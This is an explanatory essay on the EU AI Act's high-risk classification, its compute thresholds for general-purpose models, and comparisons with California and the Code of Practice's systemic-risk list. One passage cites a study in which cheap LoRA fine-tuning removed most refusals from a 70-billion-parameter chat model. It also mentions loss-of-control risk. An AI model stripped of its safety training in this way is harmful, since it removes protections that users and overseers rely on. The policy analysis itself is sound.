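The conditions replace any direct assessment of risk. The European Commission says that a provider whose system meets them does not also have to show that the system is harmless, and that some risk may remain. To compensate, the Commission wants everyone to interpret the conditions narrowly. A provider also cannot split a ranking tool into several limited modules and exempt each one, because modules that together influence a decision count as one system.

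None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act borrows the term "profiling" from the GDPR, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement or a prediction. For example, an employer's program that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions qualifies for the exemption on patterns if it works with anonymised records, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics.

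This rule makes the exemptions much narrower than they seem, since most of the listed uses consist of evaluating people. But the Commission doesn't always apply it in the draft. In one of the education examples, an exam supervisor notices a student behaving suspiciously and uses a program to check whether the student's typing and mouse movements are consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts the program because it treats it as improving finished human work. Yet the program processes personal data to evaluate a student's behaviour, which looks like profiling by the Commission's own account, and a supervisor who only has a suspicion has hardly finished the work. If the example survives in the final version, other providers could reasonably argue that a system is exempt whenever a person suspected something before using it.

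### One hiring tool, five versions

Suppose a logistics company buys software to help it hire a warehouse supervisor. In the simplest version, a recruiter lists the job's tasks and required skills, and the software turns them into a job description. The European Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task, so the tool is exempt from the high-risk category.

In the second version, the recruiter types only "warehouse supervisor, night shift", and the software sets the qualifications. It might require five years of unbroken experience because the company's previous supervisors had it, which would exclude many people who took time off to raise children. The finished advertisement might look much the same, but the Commission considers this version high-risk because the software now affects who can get the job. The Commission also notes that drafting requirements from past recruitment patterns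 can increase the risk of discrimination.

The third version compares the applicants' CVs with the description and ranks them. This is the clearest case in the high-risk class. The European Commission uses "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as its example on its public page about the Act.

In the fourth version, the software ranks the applicants, but a recruiter can override the ranking and makes the final choice. The system stays in the high-risk class because the recruiter's review does not change what the software is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use oversight as a reason to leave the class. In practice, if 400 people apply and the recruiter has time to read only 20 files, the software has in effect rejected the other 380, however carefully the recruiter reads. Human involvement affects the classification only as evidence that the software's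 own task is minor, as it was in the first version.

In the fifth version, the software only arranges interviews. It matches calendars, sends reminders and passes on a request for a sign language interpreter. This version is also exempt, because none of these tasks contributes to choosing a candidate.

Some tools related to hiring, such as a program that flags discriminatory wording in advertisements, are outside the high-risk class because they do not recruit or select anybody. Unlike exempt tools, they leave no written assessment or database entry. If a tool is exempt, an authority can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that used the exemption to evade the rules.

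### What a list of decisions leaves out

Freshfields finds that, in the Commission's examples, AI is typically high-risk when it materially influences a decision about an individual, especially one that affects the person's rights or access to a job, education, credit or benefits. Most of the list fits this pattern, with exceptions such as the entries on infrastructure and on influencing elections. The list should therefore help authorities with cases in which somebody wrongly loses a loan or a university place, because the file will describe how the system reached its result and an identifiable person can complain.

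Harm to a group can be harder to notice. Legislators had discrimination in mind when they listed employment, and the criteria for adding new uses mention harm that falls disproportionately on one group. But several entries apply only if the system evaluates a "natural person", not a company, so a model that scores firms by their accounts is not classed as high-risk. If it learned to mark down every firm in one poor district, lending there would largely stop, and owners, employees and customers would suffer, but the model would not have evaluated any of them. According to the European Commission, the credit entry does not cover even an owner who personally guarantees the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

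Harm that is small for each person but affects many is the hardest to fit into a list of decisions. The Commission's draft excludes from the high-risk class a program that ranks vacancies for a job seeker, because the candidate starts and controls it and no employer sees the result. If 500,000 women used such a program and it steered them towards jobs paying €300 a year less than those it showed to similar men, together they would lose €150 million a year. No employer would have rejected them, and hardly any of them could discover the difference from their own screens. The same ranking would be high-risk if an employment agency's staff used it to match people with vacancies.

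The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act listed the systems that recommend posts on the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final Act left them out. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires these platforms to assess risks to society.

A list also works poorly for uses its drafters did not have in mind. Annex III includes systems that recognise emotions, but the Act defines these as working from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of a person's typing. A call centre program that detects anger in a customer's tone of voice is therefore high-risk. The Commission says that inferring emotion from the content of typed text does not involve biometric data. That distinction probably seemed harmless in 2021, when few people confided in a machine in writing. A chatbot can now infer from words alone that a user is desperate, and this does not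 make it an emotion recognition system under the Act.

The European Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses to fill such gaps without a new law. It can do this only within the eight existing areas, and only if the new use poses a risk at least as great as that of uses already listed. There is no agreed method for comparing these risks. Adding a use outside the eight areas requires the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

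### Harm as a breach of rights

Older product safety law is mostly about injury, illness and damage to property. The AI Act adds harm to the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. This addition explains most of Annex III, because an unfair exam mark or loan refusal does not injure anyone physically. The preamble also includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection under fundamental rights. In principle, the Act recognises almost any kind of harm, but the duties that would reveal it apply only to a short list of uses.

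One sociological analysis of the Act and its drafts, based on Niklas Luhmann's theory of how societies communicate about risk, argues that this framing leads to contradictions. Legislators treat fundamental rights as a fixed standard that AI must respect, but also as something AI may damage so badly that existing law cannot protect it. They present the high-risk class as the result of assessing risk, but the things at risk are values, so deciding what belongs in the class is a political choice about which values matter most. They also ask people to trust AI systems because the systems respect their rights, although trust is needed because the systems might not. Many people subject to Annex III systems have no choice anyway. An employee, for example, cannot decline to be evaluated.

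The analysis concludes that the Act will probably not achieve its aim of creating the conditions for trustworthy AI. Each entry in Annex III is plausible, but the entries don't follow from any rule. Standards bodies will make later decisions about values, although they have little experience with fundamental rights and may settle conflicts between those rights without anybody noticing.

The political part of this argument is convincing, and the history of the list supports it, since recruitment was high-risk by declaration from the White Paper onwards. The prediction of failure is much less secure, because it rests on a reading of legal texts from before the rules applied. Legislators rank values whenever they write criminal or employment law, and such laws can work without a formula for the ranking. The contradiction over trust is less serious than it sounds. Inspectors check lifts because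 lifts can fall, and those checks are part of the reason people trust them.

Ebers, who criticised the Act's definition of AI as too broad, sees another problem with this framing. Risk regulation deals in degrees and averages, so it can accept a small chance of harm in return for a large benefit. Ebers argues that an action either violates a fundamental right or does not, and that serious harm to one person can be overlooked in a calculation about society as a whole. This contrast is slightly overstated, because courts routinely ask how severely a measure interferes with a right and whether its purpose justifies the interference. But courts judge a particular measure using evidence about the people affected, and a provider classifying a product before launch has neither.

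### Can people tell which class a system is in?

Because providers classify their own systems, the effect of the rules depends largely on whether ordinary companies can apply them. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, was an early test of this. With partner companies, appliedAI turned the draft Act into four questions: whether something is an AI system, whether the Act applies to it, whether it is prohibited, and whether it is high-risk. It then used these questions to classify 106 examples from a public library of business uses, across ten company departments.

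The study put 19 systems (18 percent) in the high-risk class and 44 (42 percent) in the low-risk class. One might have been prohibited, and the study could not confidently classify the other 42 (40 percent). The high-risk share could therefore be from 18 to 58 percent, compared with the European Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent. Results varied by department. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were clearly high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

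These percentages do not show how much of the AI on the market is high-risk. The examples were illustrations from public sources, and the library left out most industry-specific products. The 2021 and 2022 drafts that appliedAI used did not yet contain the four exemptions. appliedAI also had an interest in the result, since it wanted negotiators to write narrower and clearer rules. The reasons it gave for its doubts are more useful than the totals because they show which words were unclear. For example, it was unclear whether a bank searching for money laundering was acting "on behalf of" the police because the law obliged it to search, and whether "critical infrastructure" had a national or a European definition.

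The 2026 draft guidelines answer both questions. A firm that looks for money laundering to meet its own legal obligations is acting for itself, so its system falls outside the law enforcement entry. The infrastructure entry follows an EU directive on critical entities. At least the first answer makes the high-risk class smaller, which suggests the true share of high-risk systems in appliedAI's sample was nearer the lower end of its range. appliedAI had heard much the same from EU institutions, although it expected cautious companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt.

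In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, studied how people classify AI systems. They built a web tool that led users through the final Act as a series of questions, with definitions and examples. They tested it on 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified a real project while the researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone while the tool recorded their clicks.

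Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the product route, which asks whether any of 20 EU product laws applies and whether it requires an independent assessment. In the observed sessions, people also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component", partly because other EU laws define the latter differently. Someone who knows the term from machinery law could misclassify a product without noticing. The question about prohibited practices concerns a system's intended purpose, but several people answered it by imagining how their system might be misused, and often got the wrong class as a result. Ten of the eleven filled in a questionnaire after these sessions, and only half of those who gave an opinion felt confident using the tool by themselves.

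Schnitzer and colleagues did not check whether the 67 participants reached the right class. Each person brought a different system, so there was no common set of answers, and someone who found the questions easy may still have answered them wrongly. The participants also had a purpose-built tool, a tutorial and an expert to contact, which a small firm might not have. But the researchers collected their data before the Commission published any guidelines, so some of the vocabulary should now be clearer.

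To test reliability directly, researchers could ask many people to classify the same systems, compare their answers and check them against the judgement of experts. appliedAI suggested a similar test in 2023, when it invited the EU institutions to classify its unclear cases and see whether their own staff agreed. There is good evidence that classification is difficult, especially for products, but there will be no reliable error rate until someone runs such a test on the final rules. A company that wrongly classifies its system as high-risk sends officials unnecessary paperwork, while one that wrongly decides its system is not high-risk sends them nothing, and they have no easy way to discover the mistake.

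### A closed list or a judgement in each case

Ebers mainly objects that Annex III sets risk levels in advance for typical uses, with little evidence, and does not assess the risk of the actual system. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it admitted that good evidence about harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, and did not carry out its own studies of AI in use. The Council and the Parliament then added entries with little or no explanation. The Act contains criteria for extending the list, but Ebers finds no document that shows how anyone applied them to the original entries.

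Ebers considers the high-risk class both too wide and too narrow. A tool that finds duplicate records can be classed as high-risk by default because of where an office uses it, and its provider then has to justify an exemption. Health software that does not qualify as a medical device may affect patients' bodies and minds, yet its provider faces almost no duties. Ebers would prefer regulators to consider a system's concrete risks together with its benefits, and to revise the classes when evidence shows that they are wrong.

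The best argument for the list is that it provides legal certainty. A company has to know before launch which rules apply, and it can check its product against a list far more easily than it can estimate how likely the product is to violate rights, which Ebers agrees is hard to quantify. An open test would also leave that estimate to the provider, at least at first, and the provider would save money by finding the risk low. Authorities can also check whether a tool ranks applicants much more quickly than they can dispute a company's forecast of harm.

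The studies of classification weaken this defence only a little, so the case for having a list is still fairly strong. They show that the list gives less certainty in practice than its supporters hoped, but many of the difficulties came from undefined words, which guidelines can fix, and from the complexity of product law. A case-by-case test would have undefined words too, such as "significant risk".

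However, legal certainty cannot explain why the list contains these particular uses. It covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not car insurance, and it would be just as clear if it included all three. Ebers is right on this point, and part of the proposed remedy is already available because the European Commission can add, change or remove uses. Before the Commission may add a new exemption, the Act requires concrete and reliable evidence that the systems concerned pose no significant risk. Ebers wants the same standard of evidence for the list itself.

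That standard would be easier to meet for removing a use from the list than for adding one. Providers of listed systems will have to report serious incidents, so after some years the European Commission may be able to show that a listed use causes few problems. It will have no such reports for unlisted uses.

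## General-purpose models and the training-compute threshold

A list of uses such as Annex III works only if somebody has decided what a system is for. The seller of a CV-ranking program states its purpose, so an official can check it against the list. The developer of a large language model has no single purpose to state. Customers use the same model to summarise contracts, mark essays, write code and discuss their marriages, and the developer learns of many of these uses only afterwards.

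If a general-purpose model were classified only by its stated purposes, a developer who stated none would have no duties. If every possible use counted, the model would belong to all eight areas at once, and its developer would have to show before launch that it was accurate enough to mark exams, score borrowers and assess asylum seekers. Nobody can test accuracy without knowing the task. Leaving everything to the companies that build products on the model would also leave a gap, because a bank, for example, can test its own loan adviser but can't inspect the text that the underlying model learned from.

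### How the class got its name

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no term for these models. That August, researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in a report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, to describe any model trained on broad data that people could adapt to many tasks. The name drew attention to the risk that hundreds of products built on one model may all inherit its defects.

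In the Council's compromise text of November 2021, member governments mentioned "general purpose AI systems" mainly to exempt them. Selling one would bring no duties until somebody gave it a regulated purpose. By December 2022 the governments had changed their minds. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) describes the Council's later version, which defined such a system by the general functions its provider intended, such as translation, speech recognition or answering questions. A system that might serve a high-risk use had to meet the high-risk requirements, unless its provider excluded all such uses in the instructions, in good faith and with no reason to expect misuse. Providers of some of the most widely used models might therefore have avoided the requirements by adding a paragraph to their instructions.

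In June 2023 the Parliament proposed regulating "foundation models", which it defined much as Stanford had. The rules would have applied to the model itself, before anyone had built a system around it. Developers would have had to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks and document the ones they could not remove, however their customers planned to use the model.

In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper arguing that the risks lay in applications of AI and not in the technology itself. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. This argument fit the Commission's original design, which sorted systems by use. It also suited the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, which were developing large models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) notes that President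 Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. The final term, "general-purpose AI model", combined the Council's "general-purpose" with the Parliament's "model", and the definition kept Stanford's reference to training on large amounts of data. All developers of these models would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", would also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

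The three governments got part of what they wanted. Open-source models below the upper class are exempt from most of the documentation duties, and developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. But the duties are binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Negotiators also needed a way to identify the upper class, and they chose a threshold of 10^25 operations used in training. According to Chun and colleagues, this was reportedly a middle point between 10^24 and 10^26, the figures favoured by two camps around the Parliament and the Commission. If so, the threshold was based more on bargaining than on any finding that models become dangerous at that level of computation.

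### The four tests

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The figure 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and it is the only one in the Act itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold for counting as general-purpose at all, and the rule for companies that modify someone else's model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

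| Question | Main test | How the result can change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | More than 10^23 FLOP, and it generates language, or images or video from text | Narrow models above the line are out, and unusually general ones below it are in |
| Does it pose systemic risk? | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced |
| Can a smaller model join the upper class? | The Commission designates it | The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months |
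| Does a company that modifies a model become its provider? | The modification uses more than a third of the original training compute | The Commission judges each case on its facts |

The 2026 amendments did not change these numbers. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's July summary, lists no change to them and gives 10^23 as the current figure.

The European Commission derived the 10^23 threshold from a passage in the Act's preamble, which treats a model with at least a billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission first proposed 10^22, then raised the threshold because several of its reference models below 10^23 were academic or non-profit research projects that it did not consider typical.

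Its remaining reference models only loosely fit the billion-parameter idea. One has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. As a result, the smaller model is above the threshold and the larger one is below it. This may be reasonable, since training data also affects what a model can do, but it isn't what the preamble describes.

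The kind of output matters too. A model built only to transcribe speech generates text, but even at 10^24 FLOP it is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing. A chess or weather model of the same size is also excluded, because of its output. Given these exceptions, the compute threshold is a starting point for arguing about whether a model is general-purpose. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called the criterion fairly straightforward and thought companies could easily assess whether it covers their models. Companies can easily check the compute threshold, but the exceptions are harder to assess.

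### Two models on either side of the upper line

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to run through the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The formula does not suit every design, so the European Commission also accepts an estimate based on the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully they were used.

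Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Both are general-purpose models, but only the second is presumed to pose systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, learns very different things about them.

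| | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| What the developer must send unasked | Nothing | Notice of the model, and later reports of serious incidents |
| What the office can request | Technical documentation, unless the model is exempt as open-source | Technical documentation, including for open-source models |
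| What anyone can read | A summary of the training content | The same summary |

The developer of the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold. Training on this scale needs chips reserved long in advance, so the Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before the main training run starts. The AI Office could therefore hear of a model months before the public does. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures, here 3.6 × 10^25, and explains how the developer estimated it. The developer has to provide information about the model's abilities only if it disputes the classification, and its duties still apply during the dispute. It cannot use safety measures to support its case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that none exists.

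Nothing similar happens with the smaller model. The AI Office can question its developer, but it needs some reason to do so, which would probably come from a news report, a complaint or a customer.

A developer can cross the threshold by training a model of the same size on more data. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 operations at about 24 trillion tokens, and some of the Commission's small reference models were trained on 36 trillion. Estimates may also be wrong by 30 percent. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 might have used 1.04 × 10^25, and it would send no notice unless it corrected the figure as training went on.

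### When somebody else changes the model

Many European companies adapt existing models and never train their own. The one-third rule is meant to keep them out of the class unless they change a model substantially. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If a retailer trained it further on 30 million tokens of customer correspondence, that would take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

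If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 for an ordinary general-purpose model. This is 63 times lower than the limit for someone who knew the true figure, so a developer that doesn't disclose the figure can bring its customers closer to regulation. A customer of the 400-billion-parameter model would face a limit of 3.3 × 10^24 without the figure and 1.2 × 10^25 with it.

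The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let businesses build on existing models without excessive burdens, and it does this for the retailer. But small modifications can also be dangerous. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing most of the refusals from a model of that size with one graphics processor and less than $200. The rule measures how much compute a modifier used, which is a poor guide to the purpose of the modification. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, its developer still has to consider foreseeable changes of this kind, but nobody has to for models below that class.

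### What officials gain from a size test

Size is unusually practical to regulate. At the speed and utilisation the European Commission assumes for a common Nvidia chip, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 12 weeks on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $40 million. Few organisations can pay that much, and those that do leave traces such as cloud contracts, chip orders and electricity use. Makers of hiring software leave no comparable traces, since a small firm can write such a program on ordinary computers.

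Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examine for the Commission's research centre how an authority might check the training compute that developers report. It could compare a developer's estimate based on chips with one based on parameters, protect whistleblowers, and monitor large groups of chips for undeclared training runs. They also want developers to notify when they commit the resources for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and say the rules need to explain what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will cross the threshold.

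The main advantage of a compute threshold is that officials can calculate compute before a model exists, whereas they can't test its abilities until at least part of the training is finished. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the measure for this reason, and also because it is simple to apply and developers can't easily lower the figure without using less compute. The paper recommends the threshold only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and would leave the choice of safety measures to later evaluations. The filter needs to catch most of the worrying models without catching too many others.

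### Capable models below the line

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On difficult mathematics and coding tests it roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applied to the parameters in use, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 was small by comparison. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites DeepSeek in questioning whether the Commission will keep compute as its principal measure.

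Meta's Llama models come close to the worked example. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In December 2024 it released Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, and said that it performed similarly to the larger model. Much of the gain came from better post-training. If Meta released the same pair today, it would notify the AI Office about the larger model but not the smaller one, although many customers would consider them substitutes. Meta was advertising the smaller model, so its comparison may be generous, but even if that model were moderately worse, two similar products would fall into different classes.

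*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques such as teaching a model to use tools and prompting it to reason in steps. Most improved benchmark results by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a twentyfold increase. Adapting the model typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. A fivefold gain would make the 70-billion-parameter model perform like one trained with about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the compute counted under the Act would barely change. These gains were measured on particular benchmarks and can't simply be added together, but they are large enough to make a threshold based mainly on pretraining compute unreliable for models near it.

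The European Commission counts compute spent on later training and on generating training data that is not publicly available. It excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose our 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens to train a smaller one. The small model's developer must count the roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate them, but not the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent. If one company made both, the Commission might treat the small model as part of the parent's life cycle, since it defines a model broadly. A separate company would start with very little compute counted toward the threshold.

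One argument for the exclusion is that publicly available AI text is now mixed in with everything else on the web, so a developer could hardly trace the compute behind each page. Counting a parent model's training compute in full might also put thousands of modest models above the threshold. But distillation is one of the main ways to make a small model capable, so the rule is weakest where developers are trying hardest to shrink their models.

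Compute used to run a model does not count towards the training-compute threshold. A model given an hour to reason before it answers can solve problems that it cannot solve in five seconds, though its training compute is the same.

### Does compute still predict capability?

Compute predicts performance well among models that one company trains in the same way at about the same time. Research on "scaling laws" since 2020 has found that errors in predicting text fall smoothly as compute grows, and developers rely on this when they plan expensive training runs. Compute is a much weaker predictor when the models come from different companies or different years.

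*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If the central rate had continued, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026, or about 1.7 × 10^24 at the slowest rate. The study measured how well models predict text, not their skill at hacking or biology, and the extrapolation runs three years past its data. Even so, a compute threshold that marked the frontier at the end of 2023 almost certainly marks more ordinary models now.

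Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released that February. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests. Both models were very probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so they would have fallen into the same class. The comparison suggests that officials could not use training compute to rank models within that class by capability.

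*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, a model developer with an interest in lighter rules, but later evidence mostly supports her on this point. That evidence does not support dropping compute altogether, because the strongest new models still tend to come from organisations with a great deal of it. A high compute total therefore remains a good reason to examine a developer, though a low total is a poor reason to ignore one.

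### The setting, and the power to designate

A compute figure does not show where people use a model. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations that answers medical questions for 40 million people could do more damage than a larger one that three laboratories use to design alloys. The Act's definition of systemic risk accounts for this by including a model's reach as well as its effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk whatever its size.

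The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from an independent scientific panel. The criteria include the quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users, and the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission has also said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study by the Commission's research centre that offers a method for measuring and reporting how many people use a model.

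Designation could correct most of the errors described above, including DeepSeek's case. But the Commission has to notice a model first, and developers below the threshold send it no information. Public benchmarks and download counts make famous models easy to spot, but a model that reaches people through other companies' products, under other names, is harder to find.

Designation also depends on staff and political attention, and the evidence on both is mixed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold for 2026 but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority.

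### Pressure to raise the number

A fixed threshold also catches too many models as ordinary models grow. The Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which improve over time, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice say in a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu that they wrote it for only about five to 15 providers. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. The two figures don't directly conflict, since one company may have several models, but they suggest a larger class than its designers intended.

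Groups with different motives support a higher threshold. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that the code's drafters wanted an increase, along with many more staff for the AI Office. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted an increase to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts backed a revision that would let developers rebut the classification. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but by April 2026 it had not committed to a change.

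Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free staff to study the biggest models. It would also end the notices and incident reports for the 400-billion-parameter model and leave capable smaller models even further below the threshold. A higher threshold therefore makes sense only with more use of designation, which the internal note ranked lower.

Another possibility is a threshold that rises automatically with the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A class limited to models within a factor of ten of the largest known run would contain about 14 to 16 models each year. Regulators could plan staffing more easily, but a company could leave the class because a rival trained a much larger model, even though its own model had become no safer.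 Companies would also have trouble predicting their duties, especially if rivals kept their compute secret.

### California adds revenue

California's legislature first tried to regulate large models with SB 1047, which covered those that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Chun and colleagues called it arguably the strictest AI regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and because the bill ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which kept the 10^26-operation threshold.

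California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must publish its safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

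Neither model in the worked example reaches 10^26, so California would receive no report on either, even if a large company had made them. DeepSeek's R1 would also be far below the threshold. The revenue test spares smaller firms the heavier duties, which makes sense if the purpose is to match duties to resources. It makes less sense as a measure of danger, since a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale might have some of the most capable models and very little revenue.

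From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to enact any changes.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, goes further and proposes regulating the developer itself. A company would fall into the regulated category based on something like its annual spending on AI research and development. Its duties would cover how it handles risk across its whole business, including security against theft and what it does with models it has not released.

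Proponents of supervising companies rather than individual models argue partly that it has become hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Developers retrain, merge and distil models continuously, and the European Commission interprets "model" broadly because it cannot easily separate the stages. A supervisor who follows the company doesn't need to draw that line. The approach also suits dangers that arise before release. In the EU, a model used internally counts as on the market only if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. A company could run a powerful model purely for its own research without meeting either condition.

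Bank supervision works in much the same way, and some swap dealers escaped it because they were the wrong type of institution. An AI law based on spending would similarly fail to cover a small firm that distils a leading model, or a group that strips the safety training from a downloaded one for a few hundred dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the most serious new capabilities are likely to appear first in companies that spend heavily. That is a reasonable bet, but the argument is much weaker for copies of existing models, because once a company has published a model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can use and change them without appearing on the supervisor's list.

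## Which dangers get named in the EU, Britain and China

A company whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold must look for "systemic risks" and reduce them. A separate list determines which risks it looks for, and a danger missing from that list can go untested even in a model the regulator otherwise knows well. Britain and China have their own lists, and the three overlap less than one might expect.

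### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

Under the Act's definition, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

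*Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, in the Act's preamble, gives broad examples, including major accidents, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The Act leaves the detailed list to the voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that does not sign the Code still has to satisfy the Act's definition in some other way.

### From six dangers to four

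The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write the Code. They produced three drafts and a final text.

| Version | Dangers that every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the list |
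| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; loss of human oversight, now including automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the list, if large-scale and illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; loss of control; manipulation | On a separate list, for "potential consideration" |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Among the examples for a longer list that each signatory compiles |

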